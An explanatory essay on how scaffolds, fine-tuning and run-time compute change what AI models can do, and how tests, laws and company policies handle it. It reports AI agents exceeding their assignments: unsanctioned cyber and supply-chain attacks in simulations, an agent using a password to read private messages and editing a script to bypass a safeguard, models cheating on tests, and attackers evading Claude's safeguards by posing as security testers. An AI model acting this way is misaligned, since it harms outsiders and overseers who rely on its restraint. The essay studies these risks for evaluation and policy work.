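The most capable of these three models cheated least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but AISI also found no clear link between capability and cheating among all the models it tested. It attributes much of the difference to how developers train their models, including training meant to improve their behaviour. A developer can therefore make a model more capable without making it more inclined to break rules, though OpenAI's research model became more inclined to break them in at least one training run.

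### Astra and Sol in AISI's simulation

AISI's own tests had also led to attacks on outsiders. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with no known harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

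In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that the eventual victim relies on. According to TNW, a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers off completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI released Astra with restrictions on its hacking abilities.

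This is the closest to a controlled comparison of tendencies, but it isolates the effect of the weights only if both models were tested under the same conditions. AISI's summary describes a single evaluation covering several OpenAI models, so they probably faced the same simulation. It does not specify whether Sol had the same scaffold, prompt and token budget as Astra, or whether its classifiers were also off. Without those details, the nearly fivefold difference is only suggestive evidence that the new weights changed the model's behaviour.

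The percentages count completed attacks, so even identical test conditions would not separate a model's tendency to attack from its ability to succeed. If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeded in about one attempt in five while Astra nearly always succeeded, the results would look much like AISI's even though the models were equally inclined to attack. Counting attempts as well as successes would help, as would a second test that openly instructed each model to carry out the attack.

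A different simulation ranked the models the other way. The security company Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports 34 serious warnings about Astra's behaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Socket does not give a separate task count for Sol, so the two totals may not be comparable. The flagged cases included using a service's password to read private messages and changing a script to bypass a safeguard. Astra searched for passwords more often than Sol, despite receiving fewer warnings overall. One simulation is therefore not enough to judge a model's tendency to break rules, since the type of task and the opportunities it offers may affect the ranking as much as the weights do.

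## Can tests before release anticipate later scaffolds?

A company that tests a model before release uses the scaffolds that its own staff or outside testers have built by then. Customers and attackers can keep building new ones for as long as they have access to the model. If the model breaks into a test network, the testers know that it can, but a failure tells them only that it failed with that scaffold, budget and number of attempts. A test score is therefore a lower bound on latent capability, whereas judging whether a release is safe requires an upper bound. Even the lower bound holds only if the test is sound, since a model can score too high if it saw the answers in training.

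Evaluators narrow the elicitation gap mainly by improving the scaffold. They read the records of failed runs and look for causes that have little to do with the skill being tested, such as a model waiting on a stalled command. Then they fix the scaffold and test again. If they can change the weights, they can also fine-tune the model on the task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They can allow for the remaining gap with a safety margin, which Davidson and colleagues called a buffer. For example, if a company regards a score of 50% on a hacking test as dangerous and expects later scaffolds to add 10 points, it would apply its protections to any model that scores 40% or more.

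### METR's agents of March 2024

It is hard to know how large a safety margin tests need to allow for later improvements. METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether a model could be dangerous when it acts autonomously, which a small team could carry out for a few million dollars. The protocol's safety margin covered improvements the developer might make before the next round of tests, as well as those reckless or malicious outsiders might make, especially if someone stole the weights. METR then ran experiments on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how much such work might add to a model's capabilities.

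The agents attempted 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, solving programming puzzles and answering research questions. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing the agents, and each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens. The basic scaffold let the model run commands and Python code. The table shows the main results for GPT-4.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
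|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | Basic, with an example of how to behave as an agent | 5% |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% |
| June 2023 release | METR's most elaborate | 38% |

The increase from 5% to 30% came almost entirely from OpenAI's post-training, which changed the weights. It was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold.

The increase from 30% to 38% comes from METR's work on a fixed model. METR improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. It also fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The gain was not statistically significant. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

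METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. Its staff could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, without direct access to the weights, and few of the tasks resembled dangerous ones. The 25-point gain may also be too large, because they had spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model.

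Later results suggest that a margin of 8 points would have been too small. Better scaffolds added more than 24 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software repair and to GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3. Newer models also benefit from larger token budgets. AISI found that they were still improving at 50 million tokens, whereas METR's earlier agents had stopped improving by 500,000. A margin based on one generation of models can therefore be badly wrong for the next.

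### How METR tunes scaffolds now

METR's best-known measure today is the time horizon, which it calculates at a 50% success rate, while AISI uses 80%. According to Starace, METR regards its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds. Its staff spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study and less on the others. One model can look stronger than another simply because its scaffold was tuned for longer.

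METR uses two general scaffolds. ReAct is the simple loop that Starace also tested, and Triframe makes an extra model call for strategic advice before every action. In February, METR (2026) compared these scaffolds with the companies' own products, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5. Neither product beat METR's scaffolds.

This suggests testers can get a fair result on METR's tasks without copying a company's product. But Claude Code and Codex are general programming agents, and specialised scaffolds have done better than Codex at hacking, as ARTEMIS did with GPT-5 and Hacktron's with GPT-5.5. To anticipate attackers, testers would have to build an equally specialised scaffold for each dangerous task.

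### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

When testers improve a score, they learn that the earlier result was too low, but not how much higher the score could go. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability they know a model has and then trying to recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) tested methods for eliciting hidden capabilities. They fine-tuned models to perform a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows the model's real ability, so they could measure how much of it each method recovered without the password.

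Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden skills fully. A handful of examples could hardly have taught these skills from scratch, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning uncovered abilities already in the weights. Fine-tuning on one hidden skill also tended to restore others, even those with different passwords. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning often worked, but they considered it less reliable.

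In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) made the ability harder to recover by hiding it with a method based on circuit breaking, the safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues also tested. On multiple-choice questions, careful prompting still recovered the ability, but steering, which changes the network's internal activity while it runs, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked on these models. Hofstätter and colleagues found signs that combining methods helps, and recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access.

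A tester who can only send prompts to a model may therefore miss an ability that someone with the weights could recover. But the experiments favoured testers in some ways, because the researchers knew which ability to look for and people could demonstrate it. Testers may struggle to write good demonstrations of a skill like that of Claude Mythos Preview, which found flaws that human experts had missed.

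The experiments also involved abilities that a model can show in a single reply, whereas a scaffold such as Naptime lets a model run a program and react to the result. Recovering a password-locked skill is therefore weak evidence of how much such a scaffold will add in the future. When fine-tuning fails, as it largely did for gpt-oss on hacking, testers cannot be sure that another method would fail too.

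### How far published tests lag behind

Outside readers often learn what AI can do from academic papers, which usually appear long after a model's release. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined how far behind these papers are. They used a language model to screen 112,303 records and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model in an applied field such as medicine, law, programming, education or science. They could get the full text of 4,766.

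Their measure uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the index of the strongest model tested from the index of the best model available on the test date. For example, a paper that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) when Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9) was the best model available would be 7.9 points behind.

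The current version of the audit puts the median gap at 10.45 points, based on 12,668 papers. An earlier version put it at 10.85. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was still the most common model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Fewer than one in five of the full texts gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If the tests took place earlier, the best available model was weaker and the gap was smaller. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may not be typical, because medical researchers gave dates far more often than programming researchers. But assuming a delay of a year gives a similar gap of 3.83 points.

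The gap measures the choice of model, not the scaffold. Two papers that tested GPT-4o on the same day would get the same gap even if one used a single prompt and the other an elaborate agent. Gringras and Salahshoor examined elicitation separately by checking what the papers disclosed. Only 21.2% of the full texts that tested a reasoning model stated whether reasoning was on, and only 5.6% of those that tested a model able to use tools stated whether it had any. Some researchers may have used good settings without reporting them, so these figures measure how much readers can check rather than the quality of the tests.

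Gringras and Salahshoor also tried to show how much weak elicitation could lower a test score. They started from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and estimated that nine successive downgrades would reduce it to about 10%. The result is only an illustration, because the three downgrades based on measurements also switched to older models and the other six are estimates.

In 52.5% of the abstracts, the conclusions were about AI in general instead of the model tested. Readers could easily mistake such a result for the limit of what AI can do, when it is a lower bound for one model that others have already overtaken. However, papers with negative conclusions did not test noticeably weaker models than papers with positive ones, so the lag behind stronger models does not seem to explain the negative conclusions.

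### From a bare model to an agent

Many safety tests try to measure what a model tends to do, often by describing a situation and asking the model how it would act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are unlikely to predict what the same model does as an agent.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare testing models through their answers with using questionnaires in psychology. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score highly on it also behave in an extraverted way. Similarly, testers who infer an agent's behaviour from a model's answers have to assume that the answers carry over both to real situations and to the scaffolds in which people will use the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think researchers have neglected the assumption about scaffolds.

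In one of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's examples, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. An agent in the same situation would see a screen full of lunch plans, a fire safety policy and an email that mentions the replacement in passing. It would have to notice that the email was about itself, and nobody would suggest copying. An agent can also choose from many actions and carry them out over many steps, whereas the questionnaire asks for one short answer. The model may be a poor judge of what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open.

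*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested part of the question. It ran six models from six companies on four sets of questions, which checked for social bias, false beliefs, flattery of the user, and whether models refused the right requests. Each model answered every question directly and in three scaffolds, for 62,808 runs in total, of which the paper analysed 60,112. Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% in a ReAct loop, and 75.0% in a scaffold where a critic reviewed the first answer. Both differences were within the two-point margin Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to matter.

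The third scaffold split each question into parts for separate calls to the model, then combined the results. It reduced the share of safe answers to 68.6%. Much of this drop seems to have occurred because most of the questions were multiple choice and the calls that worked on the parts usually did not see the answer options. When Gringras gave them the options, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

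He then gave five models the same questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The form of the question changed the scores more than most of the scaffolds had.

| Test | Safe answers, multiple choice | Safe answers, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding flattery | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding false beliefs | 79.3% | 85.0% |

Some of these differences may come from the scoring, because ordinary software marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

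When the question format stayed the same, a scaffold made almost no difference. On multiple-choice questions, including two control sets that did not test safety, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without. This scaffold asked the full question three times and combined the answers, but did not split the question up, so the result does not show that the earlier drop would also disappear if the format stayed the same.

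Some individual changes were also large, even though the averages were small. On the flattery questions, the scaffold that split questions up lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The scaffold with a critic lowered models' accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose text contained the answer, and raised it slightly on those whose text did not. A developer could not safely assume that the average effect applied to its own model and product.

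Gringras's results contradict Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young less than they first seem to. His scaffolds changed how a model arrived at an answer, but the task was still to answer a question. The ReAct scaffold offered a calculator, a way to search the question's text and a place for notes, and the model used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. None of the models could send an email or break into a server. His study therefore supports applying a bare model's results to a scaffold that leaves the question intact, which is a much smaller step than inferring a model's actions from its answers.

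OpenAI's experiment after the Hugging Face attack is closer to what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young have in mind, because it counted agents' actual attacks on systems outside their assignment. The Codex scaffold and its prompt had a large effect. This result is preliminary, but it suggests that scaffolds can change agents' actions much more than their answers to questionnaires.

### Testing again after release

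Evaluators can also retest a model as people build new scaffolds for it, so they can measure improvements instead of guessing at them in advance. Retesting has already corrected some early results, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on ARC-AGI-3. It can also detect changes the developer makes to the model, as AISI's tests of two versions of Mythos Preview did.

A retest is easiest to interpret if only one thing changes. In January, METR (2026) switched its time-horizon tests to both a larger set of tasks and different testing software. The new estimates mostly fell within the uncertainty ranges of the old ones, but METR repeated the measurement for only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some of the oldest would have needed major changes to their scaffolds. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated,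 so it could no longer measure how much a better scaffold improved the strongest models.

Testers can try to make a result last by stating how much future change it covers. METR had judged that GPT-5, and further small improvements on similar models, were unlikely to pose a danger by automating AI research or copying themselves without permission. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether its design, training incentives, tools or access differed in ways that mattered for these risks. METR found no such difference and kept its judgement, although its estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 75 to 350 minutes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

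This approach tells testers when to retest, but only if they hear about the change. A developer can report a new model or a new tool in its own product, but an attacker will not report a private scaffold. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002's system only after the group had used it against real organisations. Retests on any schedule would also have missed the message board behind the Hugging Face attack, unless someone had thought to let large numbers of agents communicate.

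Discovering a dangerous capability after release is still useful when the developer controls access, because the developer can then add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. If the model's weights are open, the developer can warn defenders to fix their software sooner, but people can keep using the copies they have already downloaded, including in new scaffolds.

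## Do laws and company policies govern the model or the deployed system?

Unlike outside testers, a law can require a developer to retest a model when its tools change. But the main laws on advanced AI apply to companies that train very large models, identified mostly by training compute. Someone who builds a better scaffold around a finished model uses no training compute and usually has no duties under these laws. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to regulating scaffolds, because it requires the model's developer to test with them.

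### Training compute in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that much computation. The company must also test the model, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, among other duties. These duties also apply to open-weight models in the group.

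The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This could cover the gap that Ord identified, where a smaller model becomes dangerous when someone gives it far more run-time compute. But somebody would have to notice the model first, and it would be compared with the most advanced models, which also gain from extra run-time compute.

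The threshold may soon cover many more companies than intended. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and they want the Commission to raise it or also consider capabilities.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that changes another company's model takes on the developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Many companies will not know how much compute that was. *EU AI Act unpacked*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that they then use a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

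Very few of the additions described earlier come near this threshold. A prompt, a search tool or a larger token budget uses no training compute. The most compute-intensive fine-tuning method in the table from Davidson and colleagues' survey took about 2.5% of the compute used in pretraining. The largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards or teach it new skills without becoming its provider. The Commission set the threshold high to spare the many businesses that adapt models in minor ways.

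A modifier who crosses the one-third threshold usually has to document only the modification. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on every duty that applies to such models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Any further training by the developer, before or after release, belongs to the same model's lifecycle, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has had the power to fine these companies since August 2026.

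### Scaffolds in the Code of Practice

A company can show that it meets its duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate. The Code's safety chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, formally covers models and not AI systems. But it treats versions with different tools as versions of one model. Under the chapter, developers should also consider the surrounding software and run-time compute they can reasonably foresee being used with the model.

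Developers must test with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and extra run-time compute. The Code sets two minimum standards:

- The testers' elicitation must match what the people likely to misuse the model could achieve.
- The tests must match the expected use of the model, for example with an equivalent scaffold. This covers products that the developer plans and, unless it can rule out a similar use, products that it knows others have built on similar models.

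The second standard bears on the dispute about GPT-5. XBOW already had a working penetration tester that ran on Claude and Gemini, so a developer that knew about it would have had to test GPT-5 in a comparable system. OpenAI's command-line scaffold and hacking challenges might not have met that standard.

The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, though it doesn't specify how large the margin must be. Developers must reassess a model if they have good reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds, for example because the model has gained access to new tools or more run-time compute. If the developer makes such a change itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the change to customers. For its most capable models, it must normally update its report to regulators every six months.

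These rules depend on what the developer knows. A developer can hardly reassess a model because of a scaffold that a criminal group keeps private, although the Code suggests watching software repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of one. A developer can also skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences. GPT-5 and o3 scored about the same on OpenAI's hacking tests, while Pattern Labs found that GPT-5 was clearly better. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, but this condition helps little if its own tests used a poor scaffold.

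The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' published practices with the Code's standard. It found, for example, flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores based on five attempts in some tests of biological and chemical risk. Both adjust run-time compute, which is easier to increase than scaffold quality.

### The state laws

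California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European figure. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so it excludes the computing that customers use.

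Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework, and they must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides what qualifies. One company could therefore count a powerful new set of tools, while another could count only new weights.

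New York has amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, effective 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host others' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers. An earlier State Senate text had also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can pass on abilities with much less compute, so a definition based on training compute alone can miss distilled models.

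Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same threshold, which again includes later fine-tuning, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers. In the engrossed bill, an earlier version published by the Illinois General Assembly as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start in 2028 and check whether a company has followed the law and its own framework. Auditors would not have to build a better scaffold and test the model with it.

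| Rules | Who has duties | Someone else changes the weights | The developer adds tools or run-time compute | Someone else builds a scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Providers of models above 10^25 calculations, or that the Commission designates | The modifier has duties above one third of the original compute | The developer's existing duties continue | No model-provider duties for the builder |
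| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | As under the Act | New assessment if the safety case no longer holds | The developer must allow for it if foreseeable or known |
| California, New York and Illinois | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Duties probably only if the modifier's own training passes the threshold | New report if the developer considers the model substantially modified | No duties for the builder |

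All three state laws exclude harm that a model causes together with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. Applying this exclusion requires judging how much the model contributed and how much the scaffold did. GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing in the scaffold that answered nearly every question with its own code. Claude clearly contributed to GTG-1002's break-ins, since it chose and interpreted most of the steps. Harder cases will fall between these two. A court could ask whether a much weaker model in the same scaffold would have caused the same harm, but if the attack needed both a strong model and a good scaffold, the fairest answer is that each contributed materially.

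Incident reporting could reveal dangerous systems that pre-release tests missed. Under the state laws, however, a reportable incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify only as deception, if at all. The European Code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of learning that their model was involved.

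Legislators had practical reasons to choose compute despite these gaps. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, considering whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check. Training compute largely satisfies both criteria. A threshold based on latent capability would track the danger more closely, but nobody could apply it before testing the model, and the result would change as scaffolds improved.

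### Company frameworks

The companies' own policies came first, and the research organisation GovAI says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the protections each one required. The company promised to pause development if it could not put those protections in place in time.

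By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model that was far enough below the danger thresholds, or one that had passed them if stronger safeguards were ready. The policy called for a full assessment after either a rise in capability equivalent to four times the effective training compute or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. The second trigger counted later gains from scaffolds, but measured them by elapsed time because Anthropic had no better way to estimate their size.

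Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026 with version 3.0, which it presents as a way to be more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The current version, 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), is organised around a roadmap for safety work and a series of Risk Reports, with provision for outside review. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic planned to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Regular reports can cover new scaffolds even if the weights have not changed, but a scaffold that appears just after one report may go unexamined until the next. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the policy's basic principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on.

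The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can require an assessment even when there is no new model. An agent built on an existing model can need its own assessment if it substantially advances what AI can do. A significant change in how OpenAI offers a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, can also need one. The framework also calls for testing with the best scaffolds available at the time, though the dispute over GPT-5 shows how hard they are to identify.

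Each company decides whether a change is large enough to matter. The Code's rule on new tools and run-time compute is stricter on paper because a regulator can ask to see the company's reasoning.

### One set of weights, two levels of access

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. What a customer can do with the model therefore depends on which version Anthropic provides, and any difference in danger between the two comes from deployment.

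A test of Fable alone could be very misleading about what the weights can do, since its predecessor, Fable 5, refused every Cybench challenge. The European Code addresses this by requiring developers to consider the versions with the fewest safeguards when they assess a model. The state laws require a report on the risks of each new frontier model, but leave the choice of which version to assess to the company's framework.

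OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra, which it released widely while limiting the strongest hacking functions to a small group. Other customers could still use the model for programming or research. With staged access, a company can also widen access as defenders repair their software, or withdraw it if something goes wrong. Removing the hacking skill from the weights would sacrifice more of the model's benefits, and might not be possible without harming its programming ability.

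Both arrangements depend on the company keeping the weights and checking its users properly. GTG-1002 got past Claude's training by posing as security testers, and a similar group might also try to pass vetting or steal an approved customer's account. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards that are separate software. The weights OpenAI restricts are the same ones that solved AISI's hardest network with the safeguards off.

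### Arguments for controlling the model

Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so a regulator can identify them and question them before a release. Scaffolds are far easier to make, and nobody could keep a register of everyone who writes one. But every scaffold needs a model, so a protection in the weights, or a decision not to release the weights, also applies to scaffolds that nobody has invented yet.

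The evidence on exploit development supports rules that govern the model. Mythos Preview far outperformed the other models on ExploitBench, even when one of them had a proprietary scaffold. Where the weights make that much difference, controlling access to them removes most of the danger for a time.

A defender of system-level rules can reply that a regulator has to judge the weights before it knows what people will build around them, and that testing a model with a simple scaffold can miss much of what it can do. A compute threshold makes this worse because it leaves out smaller models that could become dangerous through distillation, run-time compute or a specialised scaffold. California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

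This reply shows that a single approval before release is inadequate, but not that regulators should ignore the model. They can require a safety margin and repeated assessments, as the Code does. However, a wide margin will also delay or restrict models that would have turned out to be safe.

### Arguments for controlling the system

Scaffolds, users and budgets keep changing after a model's weights are fixed, so controls on deployment can respond to changes that no test could anticipate. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that harm depends on context also supports such controls, since they can let a security team keep an ability that would be dangerous if other people had it.

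Controls on the system can also have large effects without retraining the model, as OpenAI's experiment with the Codex scaffold and Anthropic's misconfigured tests suggest. Current laws barely address precautions such as keeping test machines offline, although the state laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using models internally.

The best argument against relying on rules for safe deployment is that people who want to cause harm will not follow them, even if hospitals and software companies do. An attacker would leave out the prompt telling the model to be cautious. Operators can also make mistakes, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face.

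An attacker who uses a closed-weight model such as Claude or GPT through its developer's servers has to pass through that developer's filters and monitoring, however good the attacker's scaffold is. Anthropic could not prevent GTG-1002's first break-ins, but it could close the group's accounts. Deployment controls work against hostile users mainly because one company still holds the weights. It therefore makes sense to make that company legally responsible for controls on both the model and its deployment, and to add separate duties for businesses that run powerful agents themselves.

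### After the weights are public

Releasing the weights removes most of these options. The developer can no longer see what users do, close their accounts or withdraw the model, and users can fine-tune away its refusals for little money. European law still requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to assess its risks, but the Code's duty to protect the weights from theft ends once they are public. The American laws treat publishing weights for others to use or modify as deployment and require a report at that time.

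Much more therefore depends on the decision to release the weights. The elicitation gap matters more because nobody can recall the weights if tests underestimated the model's capabilities, and those tests need to simulate fine-tuning by a well-funded attacker, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. Filtering the training data becomes more attractive because it is one of the few protections that remain once others have the weights. The Code also suggests that a company first offer a model through its own servers and publish the weights only after it has seen how people use it.

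Controls outside the model still help. Defenders can install updates, laboratories can check who orders hazardous materials, and cloud providers can look for suspicious customers. Open weights also let defenders search their own code for flaws without sending it to anyone or needing a developer to approve their access. How these benefits compare with the risk depends on the capability. Software owners can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, whereas a society can't quickly become resistant to a new pathogen.

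An open release can also make restricting closed models less useful. The Code exempts a model from its security duties if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, because stealing it would give an attacker little. But the scaffold can affect which model is less capable. On Hacktron's test, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 beat GPT-5.5 when DeepSeek had the better scaffold and lost when both had the same one. A regulator would therefore need to compare the models using the best scaffold for each.

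If open-weight models keep improving, restrictions on a closed model protect people only until an open one catches up. That delay is still useful if defenders use it to fix their software, as Project Glasswing was meant to help them do.
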